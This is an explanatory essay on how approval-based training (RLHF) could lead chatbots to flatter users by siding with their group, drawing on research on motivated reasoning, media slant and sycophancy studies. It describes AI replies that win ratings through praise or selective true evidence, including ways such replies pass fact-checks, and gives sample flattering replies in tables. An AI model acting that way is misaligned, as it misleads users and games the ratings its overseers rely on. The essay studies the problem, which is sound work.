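# Group identity as a way for AI systems to win users' approval

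## Group-tied beliefs, approval training and simulated users

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People rate replies or choose between two of them, and training makes the favoured kind of reply more common. Many of these people hold factual beliefs that also mark them as members of a group, and people tend to think well of a source that takes their group's side. So a chatbot might earn good ratings by affirming users' group identity, without being right or changing anyone's mind.

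Two imaginary users illustrate the problem. One is an environmental campaigner who thinks there is a 20% chance that engineers can store nuclear waste safely. The other lives in an oil-producing town and thinks there is a 20% chance that global warming is mainly man-made. Each asks a chatbot about the claim they doubt, reads the reply and rates it. The two have opposing politics, so the argument below doesn't depend on which side has its facts wrong.

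*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) lists global warming and nuclear waste among the factual questions on which Americans divide by their values, although there is no logical connection between a person's answers to the two. Each answer is a group-tied belief, meaning a factual belief that others read as a sign of which group a person belongs to.

### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

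Motivated reasoning is the tendency to fit one's assessment of factual information, without noticing, to some goal other than finding out what is true. In a classic experiment from the 1950s, psychologists showed students from two Ivy League colleges a film of disputed refereeing in a football game between their teams. The students more often judged a call correct when it favoured their own college. Kahan, a Yale law professor, retells the experiment in a short piece that the journalist Mooney republished as *What is Motivated Reasoning?*. Kahan adds that "motive" is slightly misleading, because the students wanted to feel solidarity with their college but did not treat that as a reason for seeing what they saw.

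The goals include money and a good opinion of oneself. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion, from accuracy goals, where the person wants the right conclusion, whatever it is. People with accuracy goals think harder and show less of several familiar biases, though some biases remain.

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning in which people judge evidence and sources so as to keep their standing in, and loyalty to, a group whose members share a belief. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, offered it as an explanation of why white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, applied it to misinformation, arguing that people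 accept misinformation more readily, and give it up less readily, when it affirms their identity.

This can look like confirmation bias, the habit of crediting information because it fits what one already believes, but Bayes' rule shows how the two differ. The rule multiplies a person's prior odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the new evidence fits the claim than the alternative. The campaigner's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a panel of geologists reports that deep storage is safe, and an impartial reader would give the report a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds should become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

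If she has confirmation bias, she bases the likelihood ratio on her existing belief. She reasons that a panel that reaches such an improbable conclusion cannot know much, so she sets the ratio at 1 and stays at 20%. If she is protecting her identity, she bases the ratio on how believing the panel would affect her place among other campaigners, and she may also stay at 20%. Kahan argues that under identity protection, the link between her old belief and her verdict on the panel is spurious, because her commitment to the group causes both. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to separate the causes, for instance by asking her about a technology so new that she has no opinion of it. She then has no existing belief to confirm, but her group's general attitude to such technologies can still influence her.

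She could also stay at 20% without being biased. If she read the panel's report last year, her 20% already takes it into account, and rereading it should not change her estimate. So an unchanged belief is poor evidence of bias.

Wishful thinking means believing something because one would like it to be true. The campaigner has no obvious reason to wish that nuclear waste were dangerous. Like everyone else she would be better off if it were safe, and what she risks by changing her mind is her standing with people who would take it as desertion. The oil-town resident is a messier case, since he may well wish that burning oil were harmless, for the sake of his wages as much as his friendships. (In the piece that Mooney republished, Kahan says that economic interests seem unable to explain who believes what about climate change, which is why researchers went looking at identity.)

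Neither of them can believe just anything, though. Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their bias affects which memories and rules they search for to build it. A chatbot could presumably supply such justifications on request.

### How approval becomes a policy

A policy, in machine learning, is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to each possible reply to a message. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through how human approval reshapes it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

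Developers start with a model that can already write fluent replies. They show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second program that gives every reply a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one reply to the other. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the probability that people choose reply y over reply y′ is

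1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the score. Equal scores make the choice a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that the higher-scoring reply wins about 73% of the time. Lastly, developers adjust the policy towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β stands for how hard the developers push.

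Suppose the starting model sides with environmentalists in 30% of its replies to the campaigner, and those replies all score one point more than the rest. Their share rises to about 54% when β is 1 and about 76% when β is 2.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version, in which gentle optimisation makes a feature of replies more common if replies with the feature score higher on average than replies without it. Hard optimisation is less predictable because rare replies with extreme scores can dominate. The paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any measurable feature of a reply, including siding with the user's group. In both cases, this kind of training can only amplify behaviour that the starting model sometimes shows.

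Nobody has to intend the outcome. The comparison records which reply a person chose but not why, and the person may not know why either. The same is true of other approval signals, such as star ratings or continued use, which training treats as evidence of a good reply.

It is less clear than one might expect how much people favour agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the replies in three collections of human choices. They subtracted how often people chose the less agreeable reply from how often they chose the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where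 agreement was appropriate. These results fit badly with the idea that raters simply like flattery, though training can magnify a small preference, as the arithmetic above suggests.

### What a flattering reply can do

In ordinary English, sycophancy is insincere praise of powerful people, usually for gain, according to the dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). AI researchers mostly leave out the motive and use the word for a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's beliefs or identity, or to what the user wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or balance. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). The experts differed substantially over which behaviours count as sycophantic, though 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

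A reply can agree with the user's claim. It can also praise or excuse the user as an individual, with no reference to a group, which is personal validation. Identity affirmation is a reply that praises or sides with the user's group, whether or not it makes any factual claim. For the two example users, the replies might run like this:

| | To the campaigner | To the oil-town resident |
|---|---|---|
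| Agreement | "You're right, nobody knows how to store this waste safely." | "You're right, most of the warming is natural." |
| Personal validation | "You have clearly thought hard about this." | "That is a sharper question than most people ask." |
| Identity affirmation | "Environmentalists watched this industry when nobody else would." | "Oil towns kept the country running and got lectures for thanks." |

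A single reply can mix these, or do one while doing the opposite of another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says he thinks he did something wrong and is told he did not. The reply contradicts him but still tells him what he hoped to hear.

Praise and agreement can also occur separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, point out that a model can over-praise users while disagreeing with them. They measure how far the praise in a reply exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, so congratulating an engineer on simple arithmetic counts as excess. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praised users in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025)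 likewise defines agreement and praise as separate behaviours, and tests them only on questions the model can demonstrably answer correctly, so that mistakes caused by lack of knowledge are not counted as sycophancy.

Siding with the user's group has received less attention as a behaviour in its own right. Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and their grid has no separate cell for the user's group. They class a model that tailors policy recommendations to a user's "stated political beliefs or identity" as deferring to the user's position. But the campaigner can give an identity cue, by mentioning that she campaigns, without stating an opinion on nuclear waste. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats identity and opinion as separate axes and finds that language models' susceptibility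 to one can differ from their susceptibility to the other.

Identity affirmation doesn't have to contain anything false, either. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats flattery as related to deception but distinct from it, since a flatterer can amplify partial truths and leave out faults. A fact-checker might find little to correct in the sentence about environmentalists watching the industry.

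### Simulated users

Researchers can find out whether a policy will learn to exploit people only by giving it the chance. Experiments on people can partly test this. Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real quarrel from their own lives, for eight rounds, with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic, but steered them towards fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Training a policy on the same people for thousands of rounds, to see which weaknesses it finds, would be slow, expensive and hard to defend ethically.

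A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person during a chatbot's training or testing. Its state is whatever the program tracks about the user, such as a belief, a preference, or source trust (the user's estimate of how reliable the chatbot is). A transition rule T determines how the state changes after each reply, and a feedback rule F turns the state and the reply into a rating. If s is the state and a is the reply, the next state is T(s, a) and the rating is F(s, a).

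A simple version of the campaigner could have a single number, 0.20, as her state. Her transition rule moves that number part of the way towards the probability the chatbot asserts, and her feedback rule gives a higher rating the closer the asserted probability is to her own. A policy trained on her ratings will soon learn to assert 20%.

Even such a crude simulation is very useful, because researchers can read the user's state directly, whereas a living person offers only ratings and self-reports. They can also reset the same user to 20%, send a different reply and compare the results. This makes it easy to measure an induced shift, a change in the user's preferences or beliefs that the system caused. But the simulation contains only what its author wrote into it. If neither rule mentions the campaigner's group, praise for environmentalists cannot change her rating, and training will not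 show whether it would have changed a real campaigner's.

Some tests don't use a simulated user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prepared 3,298 messages in advance, each for an invented persona, and graded a single reply to each. Every model receives the same messages, so their replies can be compared directly. But without a simulated user, there are no user ratings for a policy to learn from and no user beliefs that could shift.

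### The question in dispute

A policy can gain approval from users like these without changing their beliefs. For example, the campaigner rates a reply highly if it praises environmentalists and leaves out whether waste storage is safe, but afterwards she still gives the claim a 20% probability.

This might not work. Identity protection concerns a person's standing among other people, and Du and colleagues observe that a conversation with an AI system usually has no audience. Her fellow campaigners will probably never learn how she rated the reply. She may still defend the group in a private chat if that defence is as automatic as Kahan's football example suggests, but the effect could be weak if it depends on an audience.

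One answer, which follows from Kahan's theory, is that people reward whoever sides with their group, so the praise alone earns the high rating. A rival answer is that people trust sources that tell them what they already think likely, so praise for environmentalists helps only to the extent that the campaigner takes it as a sign that the chatbot agrees with her about waste. Others hold that affirming people's identity makes them more willing to hear unwelcome facts, in which case her 20% should change once the reply also includes the geologists' report. Or the group may matter little, and she would have rated any compliment just as highly.

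## The view that people reward whoever sides with their group

The campaigner would gain very little from being right about nuclear waste. Governments, courts and power companies will decide where the waste goes, and her opinion won't affect whether it leaks. But her friends are mostly people she met through campaigning, and they would notice if she changed her mind.

Kahan built a theory on this imbalance. He thinks that most people who get science wrong are reasoning well, but about how to get on with their own group. His theory opposes what he calls the public irrationality thesis, which holds that people get science wrong because they know little about it and reason carelessly, and that this lets special interests mislead them.

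### Why defending the group's belief can pay

Once a belief about climate or nuclear risk has become a sign of group membership, it affects how people treat whoever holds it. The campaigner's one vote and one household's spending won't make her or anyone she loves noticeably safer. But if she announces that the waste is safe, she may lose friends, invitations and perhaps her job. So she has, in Kahan's words, a "bigger personal stake in fitting in" than in getting the science right, and she benefits from reading evidence in a way that keeps her in line with the group.

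To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the right policy on nuclear waste is worth $1 million to her, and there is a 1 in 10 million chance that her opinion decides it. Being right is then worth an average of ten cents to her. If siding with the geologists carries a 1% chance of ending a friendship she values at $5,000, her expected loss is $50, which is 500 times what she gains by being right.

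The argument doesn't apply to whether her car's brakes work, because she would suffer from that mistake herself and no group cares what she thinks about it. It would also be weaker for the oil-town resident if he were buying a house on a low-lying coast. In Informal Science's *Identity*, a 2017 interview, Kahan says he understands identity broadly, as belonging to any affinity group whose members are connected, often without being conscious of it. Environmental campaigners and oil towns both seem to fit that definition.

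One objection is that friends can punish her only for what she says, so she could privately accept the geologists' report and keep quiet. A defender can reply that pretending in front of close friends for years is tiring and that people are bad at it, so sincere belief is an easier way to stay in good standing. That is plausible for friends, but if people were only pretending, a private chat with a chatbot would be the one place where they could stop and reward a correct answer. The view therefore applies to chatbots only if the loyalty is sincere enough to survive in private.

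Kahan's use of "rational" is contentious. *The expressive rationality of inaccurate perceptions* (Kahan, 2017) accepts that identity-protective cognition produces inaccurate perceptions, but denies that being rational means forming accurate beliefs. A commentary on his work at Econlib (2016), an economics site, concedes at most that "a little rationality is a dangerous thing". The dispute matters little for approval training, because a model learns from what people reward, whether or not they are rational to reward it.

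Some researchers pay participants for correct answers, to find out what they really believe. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Kahan argues that payment spoils the experiment because it gives people a reason to be accurate that they lack in ordinary political life, so he considers their unpaid answers the real ones. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply at home is also unpaid, and loses nothing by giving five stars to a reply that is wrong about nuclear waste. Professional raters may have instructions to reward accuracy, so by the same reasoning group loyalty should affect their ratings less.

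Reading evidence this way can suit each person and still be bad for everyone, because the public will struggle to agree on which dangers are real. Kahan blames the social meanings that have become attached to the facts, and wants communicators to keep those meanings away from new questions. A chatbot that answers a question about waste storage by praising environmentalists would do the opposite, because it would remind the campaigner that the question is tied to her group.

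### Evidence from risks and experts

The 2007 study of the "white male effect", the tendency of white men to worry less about risks than women and minorities do, supports the idea that group values influence which dangers people accept. Earlier researchers had traced the effect to a subset of white men who worried very little about almost any risk and tended to hold individualistic and anti-egalitarian attitudes. Kahan and colleagues found the usual explanations inadequate. Differences in knowledge do not explain the effect, since the gap persists after controlling for education, and a gap between the sexes appears even among scientists who specialise in risk. Women's role as caregivers cannot explain a difference between races. Feeling politically powerless explains only part of the pattern.

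They then surveyed 1,800 people about their values and their fears. Race and sex influenced perceived risk only in combination with particular worldviews. They propose that people become sceptical of claims that an activity central to their role in life is dangerous. The oil-town resident fits this explanation well, since a claim about carbon emissions is also a criticism of his town's work. In their view, groups other than white men also face threats to their identities and show distinctive patterns of fear as a result.

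But this is a survey, and people with different worldviews also read different newspapers and know different people, so it can't show that loyalty caused anyone to dismiss a warning. It also contains no data on how people treat the source of a warning.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested that directly in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They recruited about 1,500 American adults and measured their values on two scales. The sharpest contrast was between hierarchical individualists, who respect rank and want people left to look after themselves, and egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and collective responsibility. Each participant imagined a friend who was undecided about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. The friend planned to read a book on the subject and wanted to know whether its author seemed a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

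The fictitious author had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers kept these credentials the same but varied whether the excerpt from his book presented the risk as high or low. When he described man-made global warming as real and dangerous, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he called the evidence inconclusive, hierarchical individualists were more inclined than egalitarian communitarians to trust him. The researchers found similar divisions over nuclear waste and handguns.

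They also asked what most expert scientists believe, and the groups gave different answers, including on whether deep underground storage of nuclear waste is safe. The experiment suggests how this could happen. If the campaigner counts a geologist as an expert only when he doubts that storage is safe, she will find that most experts doubt it, even if she counts honestly.

This experiment resembles the chatbot case in one way, because vouching for an author to a friend is a bit like giving a reply a high rating. It also partly answers the worry that a private chat has no audience. The participants filled in a survey with none of their friends watching, and their values still predicted whom they trusted.

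But the author only took a position on a factual question and didn't praise anyone, and a position that suits a person's group is usually one the person already holds. Someone who gives safe storage a 20% chance has some reason to doubt an author who asserts it, even without a group to please, so differences in how much people trust the source could produce the same result. The critics also argue that the theory predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus should only push the groups further apart. They report that studies have mostly failed to find this, and that on climate change the evidence suggests the opposite.

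Another of Kahan's experiments is closer to group affirmation. For *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), he gave people a few word problems whose obvious answers are wrong, a standard test of whether someone stops to think. He told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and told others that people who reject it do better. He then asked everyone whether the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is. Both liberals and conservatives rated the test as better evidence when it made the other side look closed-minded.

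The participants here learned about the two groups, not about the climate. They rated the test more highly when it reflected well on their side, which is roughly how a campaigner would treat a chatbot if the view is correct. Existing beliefs could also explain the result, because a liberal who already considers liberals more open-minded will find a test that agrees more believable. Rating a psychological test is also different from rating a chatbot's reply.

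The effect was strongest in the people who had scored highest on the word problems. Kahan takes this as evidence against the public irrationality thesis, because if carelessness caused the bias, careful thinkers should be the least biased. Kahan, Peters and colleagues made a similar argument in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, based on an experiment on skill with numbers, though critics dispute it. If the result holds up, developers probably can't solve the problem by hiring cleverer raters.

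### Belonging, and news that readers enjoy

In Kahan's theory, the reward for loyalty comes from other people. Van Bavel and Pereira (2018) give identity a wider role in *The Partisan Brain*, a review of research on party loyalty. They propose that people weigh accuracy against other goals, such as belonging, status and seeing their own side as morally good, and believe what suits their party when those goals together outweigh accuracy. They cite evidence that party loyalty can affect memory and perception as well as considered opinions.

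Their model organises other people's findings and concerns political parties, so it is at best indirect evidence about a campaigner and her chatbot. It does help explain why group identity could matter in a private chat, because belonging feels good even when nobody is watching. It also suggests that praise could be enough. If the campaigner doubts the geologists partly because it gives her a sense of belonging, a chatbot can give her some of that feeling by praising her, without saying anything about waste.

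Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), two economists, supply the other half of the account in *The Market for News*, which explains what a business does once its customers enjoy hearing that they are right. In their model a newspaper learns a fact d and prints a report n. The reader already holds a belief b. She dislikes slant, which costs her χ(n − d)², and she dislikes being contradicted, which costs her φ(n − b)². The report that she would enjoy most is

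n = (χd + φb) / (χ + φ)

which is an average of the truth and her own opinion. If the evidence puts the chance of safe storage at 80%, she believes 20%, and she minds both things equally, the best report for her says 50%. If she minds contradiction three times as much as slant, it says 35%.

When all readers share a belief, competition between newspapers lowers prices but doesn't change the slant. When readers disagree, competing newspapers divide the readers between them, and each may slant its news further than its own readers' opinions. Someone who read both newspapers could still get a fairly accurate picture by averaging them. A chatbot that adapts to each user is more like a newspaper with a single subscriber, and the campaigner is unlikely ever to see the answers the oil-town resident gets.

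However, group identity plays no part in these readers' tastes. They like having their beliefs confirmed, and would get nothing from a newspaper that complimented environmentalists but left out the news. So the model shows how a supplier comes to cater to its audience, but leaves open whether the audience wants agreement with its beliefs or affirmation of its group.

### The claim as a formula

Applied to chatbots, the view comes to this:

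approval = usefulness + agreement + g × group affirmation

Usefulness is how much the reply helps with what the user asked. Agreement is how well the reply's factual claims match what she already thinks, and is negative when they contradict her. Group affirmation is how much the reply sides with her group, and is negative when she takes it as a slight on the group. The weight g is how much she cares about group affirmation, and is 0 if she doesn't care at all.

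Suppose the campaigner asks whether engineers can store nuclear waste safely, and the chatbot can give one of three replies. Reply A corrects her by explaining the geologists' report. Reply B lists leaks and delays at storage sites but omits the report. Reply C praises campaigners for holding the industry to account and suggests questions to ask at a public hearing, but makes no claim about safety. The numbers below are invented.

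| Reply | Usefulness | Agreement | Group affirmation | Approval if g = 0 | Approval if g = 1 | Her belief afterwards (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects her | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 35% |
| B: selected confirming evidence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| C: praises campaigners, no claim | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 20% |

If she doesn't care about affirmation, B ranks first and C last. C overtakes A once g passes about 0.09, so with these numbers even a slight taste for affirmation puts the empty reply ahead of the correct one. C overtakes B once g passes about 0.71, so it ranks first when g is 1.

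Training would widen the gaps. If the approval totals are used as reward scores (r) and the starting model gives each reply a third of the time, the ideal-case rule makes each reply's probability proportional to e^(βr). With β at 5 and g at 1, C's share rises to about 73%, while B gets 27% and A gets less than 1%. With g at 0, B gets 82%, A gets 11% and C gets 7%.

The example makes the view look stronger than it is in one respect, because it puts the evidence and the praise in separate replies. A chatbot could combine B's evidence with C's praise. At g = 1 that reply would score 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7, well ahead of C, and it would presumably lower her belief to 10%, as B does. Taken at face value, then, the formula predicts a policy that offers both evidence and praise and changes her belief.

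C can score highest when misleading claims are penalised. Suppose the developer checks facts and takes one point off any reply that presents evidence selectively. The combined reply falls to 0.7, which puts C back in the lead at 1.1. C would pass a fact-check, so a developer who penalises false agreement without also checking for group praise may push the policy towards C.

Adding C's praise to reply A's correction gives 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is still less than C's total. But A starts with −0.3 for affirmation only because she hears the correction as an attack on campaigners. If she heard it as plain geology, the total would be 1.2, and the honest reply would score higher than C. Kahan's advice to keep social meanings away from facts would matter for a chatbot in this case.

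### What would refute it

The view predicts that people will rate an answer higher when it sides with their group, even when usefulness and agreement are held fixed. Researchers could show environmental campaigners the same answer about waste storage with one sentence changed, so that some read praise for environmentalists and others something equally pleasant about an unrelated group. Those who read the praise for environmentalists should give higher ratings. Praise for oil towns should lower the campaigners' ratings and raise those of oil-town residents. These differences should be larger for people who care more about their group, and smaller on questions not associated with any group, such as the boiling point of water.

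Agreement is hard to hold fixed. A campaigner who reads praise for environmentalists may guess that the chatbot shares her doubts about storage, and reward it for agreeing with her. Every version of the reply should therefore state the same probability, say 60%, so that she doesn't have to guess. The researchers should also ask her afterwards what she thinks the chatbot believes. If praise raises ratings only among people who misremember the 60% as something lower, the effect should be attributed to perceived agreement.

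Precise estimates of g close to zero would refute the view if they came from several groups on both sides of politics and concerned questions on which those groups are known to disagree. A single null result from a small experiment would not be enough. A positive g would also undermine the view if it were the same for every compliment, because group membership would then explain none of the effect.

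A positive g would not show whether Kahan's explanation is right. People might reward affirmation because they fear for their standing in the group, as Kahan proposes, or because they enjoy feeling they belong, as Van Bavel and Pereira's model allows. Researchers could tell some participants that other members of their group will see their ratings. If g is large only for those participants, standing is the more likely reason, and a chatbot that talks to people in private would gain much less approval by praising their group.

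## The view that agreement with prior beliefs explains it

Suppose the campaigner doesn't care what other campaigners think of her and only wants to know whether nuclear waste is dangerous. She still has a reason to prefer a chatbot that agrees with her. She can't inspect the storage sites, so she has to judge the chatbot by whether its answers seem right to her, and they do if they fit what she already believes.

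Economists developed this idea to explain why newspapers slant their reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, describe readers who follow Bayes' rule and don't know how good each newspaper is. These readers infer that a newspaper is better when its reports match their expectations. Newspapers want a reputation for quality, so they slant their reports towards what their customers believe, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers enjoy hearing that they are right. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an article for general readers, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that slant can arise even when readers don't have this preference.

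### How agreement earns trust

The campaigner gives an 80% probability to H, the claim that engineers cannot store nuclear waste safely. She has never used this chatbot, and thinks it is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time).

A good chatbot asserts H if H is true and it gets the answer right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if H is false and it gets the answer wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That makes 0.74 in total. A useless chatbot asserts H half the time. If the chatbot asserts H, the probability that it is good becomes

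(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.74 / 1.24 ≈ 60%

If it denies H, the probability becomes 0.26 / 0.76, or about 34%. So a single answer can raise her trust by ten points or lower it by sixteen, even though she can't check whether the answer is true.

The effect builds up. If the chatbot agrees with her on three unrelated questions, each of which she answers with 80% confidence, her trust reaches about 76%, and if it contradicts her on all three, her trust falls to about 12%. Someone with the opposite opinions who reads the same answers will end up at the other figure.

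She will also judge the answers differently. Before she knows which kind of chatbot she has, she expects it to be right 70% of the time. She therefore thinks an answer that asserts H is about 90% likely to be correct, and an answer that denies H about 37% likely. If a developer asks her to reward accuracy and she sincerely tries to, she will rate the answer that asserts H far higher. Kahan's theory suggested that instructions to reward accuracy would weaken the influence of group loyalty on professional raters. On this account, the instructions would change little, because the raters are already trying to be accurate.

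The unwelcome answer still lowers her belief in H from 80% to about 63%, even though it makes her trust the chatbot less.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers get independent evidence about the truth. To see why with the same numbers, suppose storage is in fact safe and the campaigner later learns this for certain. Her trust in a chatbot that had agreed with her drops to about 17%, while her trust in one that had contradicted her rises to about 64%. If she takes answers at face value, a chatbot that has the correct answer earns more trust on average by agreeing with her as long as the chance that she finds out is below about 35%. People soon discover whether a recipe works, but it may take centuries to learn whether a waste store will leak. Either way, a user who rates a reply seconds after reading it does so before any such evidence can reach her.

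The same calculation implies that agreement should have no effect when a user thinks a claim is exactly 50% likely to be true. She can't learn anything about the chatbot's quality from its answer, so her trust in it stays at 50% whichever answer it gives. Thaler (2020) tested this case in *The Fake News Effect* and found that Americans still considered news that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true. So prior beliefs probably don't explain everything, but they could still explain a good deal.

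A weakness of the 2006 model is its short time span. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, call it "essentially static" because it doesn't explain how differences in trust could last. In their own model, a person follows a long series of issues and never learns the truth about any of them. She works out whom to trust by comparing each source's reports with her own reasoning, which she assumes is unbiased.

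If her reasoning is poor, even a perfect source will agree with her conclusions only slightly more often than chance, so a small bias can mislead her badly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the campaigner's own conclusions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.1 with the standard campaigners' line, and that the truth and the line are unrelated. A source that is always right will have a correlation of 0.1 with her conclusions, but so will a source that knows nothing and repeats the line, so she can't tell them apart by how well they agree with her. Following a wider range of sources may not help, since she would judge them all by the same faulty standard.

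Gentzkow and colleagues include motivated reasoning among the possible causes of the initial bias, so the dispute with Kahan is less clear-cut than it appears. Loyalty to other campaigners could slightly bias her reasoning, and honest learning about sources could then turn that bias into a firm distrust of geologists.

### A rational user and a chatbot that always agrees

Those models explain why agreement earns trust. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied how agreement affects beliefs over a long conversation. Some people had reportedly become convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to chatbots for weeks. The researchers wanted to explain why, and to find out whether it could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

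Their simulated user is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, for example whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws a few pieces of evidence that bear on the question. It doesn't know the true answer.
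3. It chooses what to report to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule and begins the next round.

An impartial chatbot picks one of its pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim would most raise the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. If she changes her mind in the next round, it supports the new opinion. The parameter π is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. In the basic version of the model, the user assumes that every reply is impartial.

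The researchers started the user at 50% and gave the chatbot two pieces of evidence per round. Each piece had a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. Each reply therefore multiplied or divided the user's odds by 1.5, so she needed 12 more replies on one side than on the other to get from 50% to 99%. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point.

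This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it kept rising until it reached one half under constant sycophancy. The replies then contain no information about the world, so the user is equally likely to become certain of the truth or the falsehood, depending on which opinion she happened to express first.

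The figure of one half depends on her starting at 50%. Suppose storage is safe and the campaigner, who is 80% sure it isn't, talks to a chatbot that is always sycophantic, under the same rules. She would end up certain that storage is unsafe about 99% of the time, because she would usually start by saying so, and each reply would make her more likely to say it again.

To check that agreement was the cause, rather than false information in general, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user said. It also misled some users, but fewer than the agreeing chatbot did at every value of π above zero.

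They then tried two remedies. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true statements, so that a sycophantic reply could only select from the evidence it had drawn. Fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but the rate still rose with π. When a user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two pieces of evidence will find at least one in her favour 64% of the time, since the chance that both point to the truth is 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%. Fact-checking each reply on its own would not reveal this selection, because every reply is true.

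The second remedy was to warn the user, who then knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so (π). She estimates π as the conversation goes on. Far fewer warned users became certain of the falsehood, but the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because the user can tell that a chatbot that agrees so often is sycophantic, and she stops treating its replies as evidence.

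With both remedies in place, the rate was lower than for unwarned users but still rose with π. Truthful sycophancy misled warned users more than sycophancy that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts is harder to detect.

The researchers chose their settings somewhat arbitrarily, though they report that other choices give the same general pattern. The user in the model belongs to no group and never rates a reply, so the model is evidence about how agreement affects beliefs but can't show why people would reward agreement.

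The results for warned users raise a difficulty for the idea that rational users reward agreement. In the trust calculation above, the campaigner considered only good and useless chatbots. Suppose she thinks a flatterer, which always agrees with her, is as likely as either of those. Her trust that the chatbot is good now starts at one third. If it asserts H, her trust becomes 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5 + 1), which is still about 33%, so agreement does not raise it. If it denies H, she can rule out the flatterer, and her trust rises slightly to 34%.

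This account works best for people who don't suspect flattery, and it implies that agreeable chatbots should lose their advantage as users learn about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. Some people become sceptical of a chatbot when they notice it is sycophantic, but others accept the behaviour and even like it, which is hard to explain if all they want is the truth.

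### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

A chatbot can mislead a rational user without picking the most persuasive claim. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that draws its examples as though the user's hypothesis were true, while the user assumes they are a fair sample of the world.

They prove that such examples leave users' beliefs, on average, exactly where they began. Suppose evidence favours H 60% of the time if H is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The campaigner states H 80% of the time, and 60% of the evidence she then receives favours it. The other 20% of the time she states the opposite, and 40% of the evidence favours H. She therefore has a 56% chance of receiving evidence for H, which would raise her belief to about 86%, and a 44% chance of receiving evidence against it, which would lower her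 belief to about 73%. Weighted by these chances, her average belief is still 80%.

She learns nothing because that calculation doesn't depend on whether storage is safe. If storage is safe, the first piece of evidence from an honest chatbot would lower her belief to about 78% on average, and further evidence would keep lowering it.

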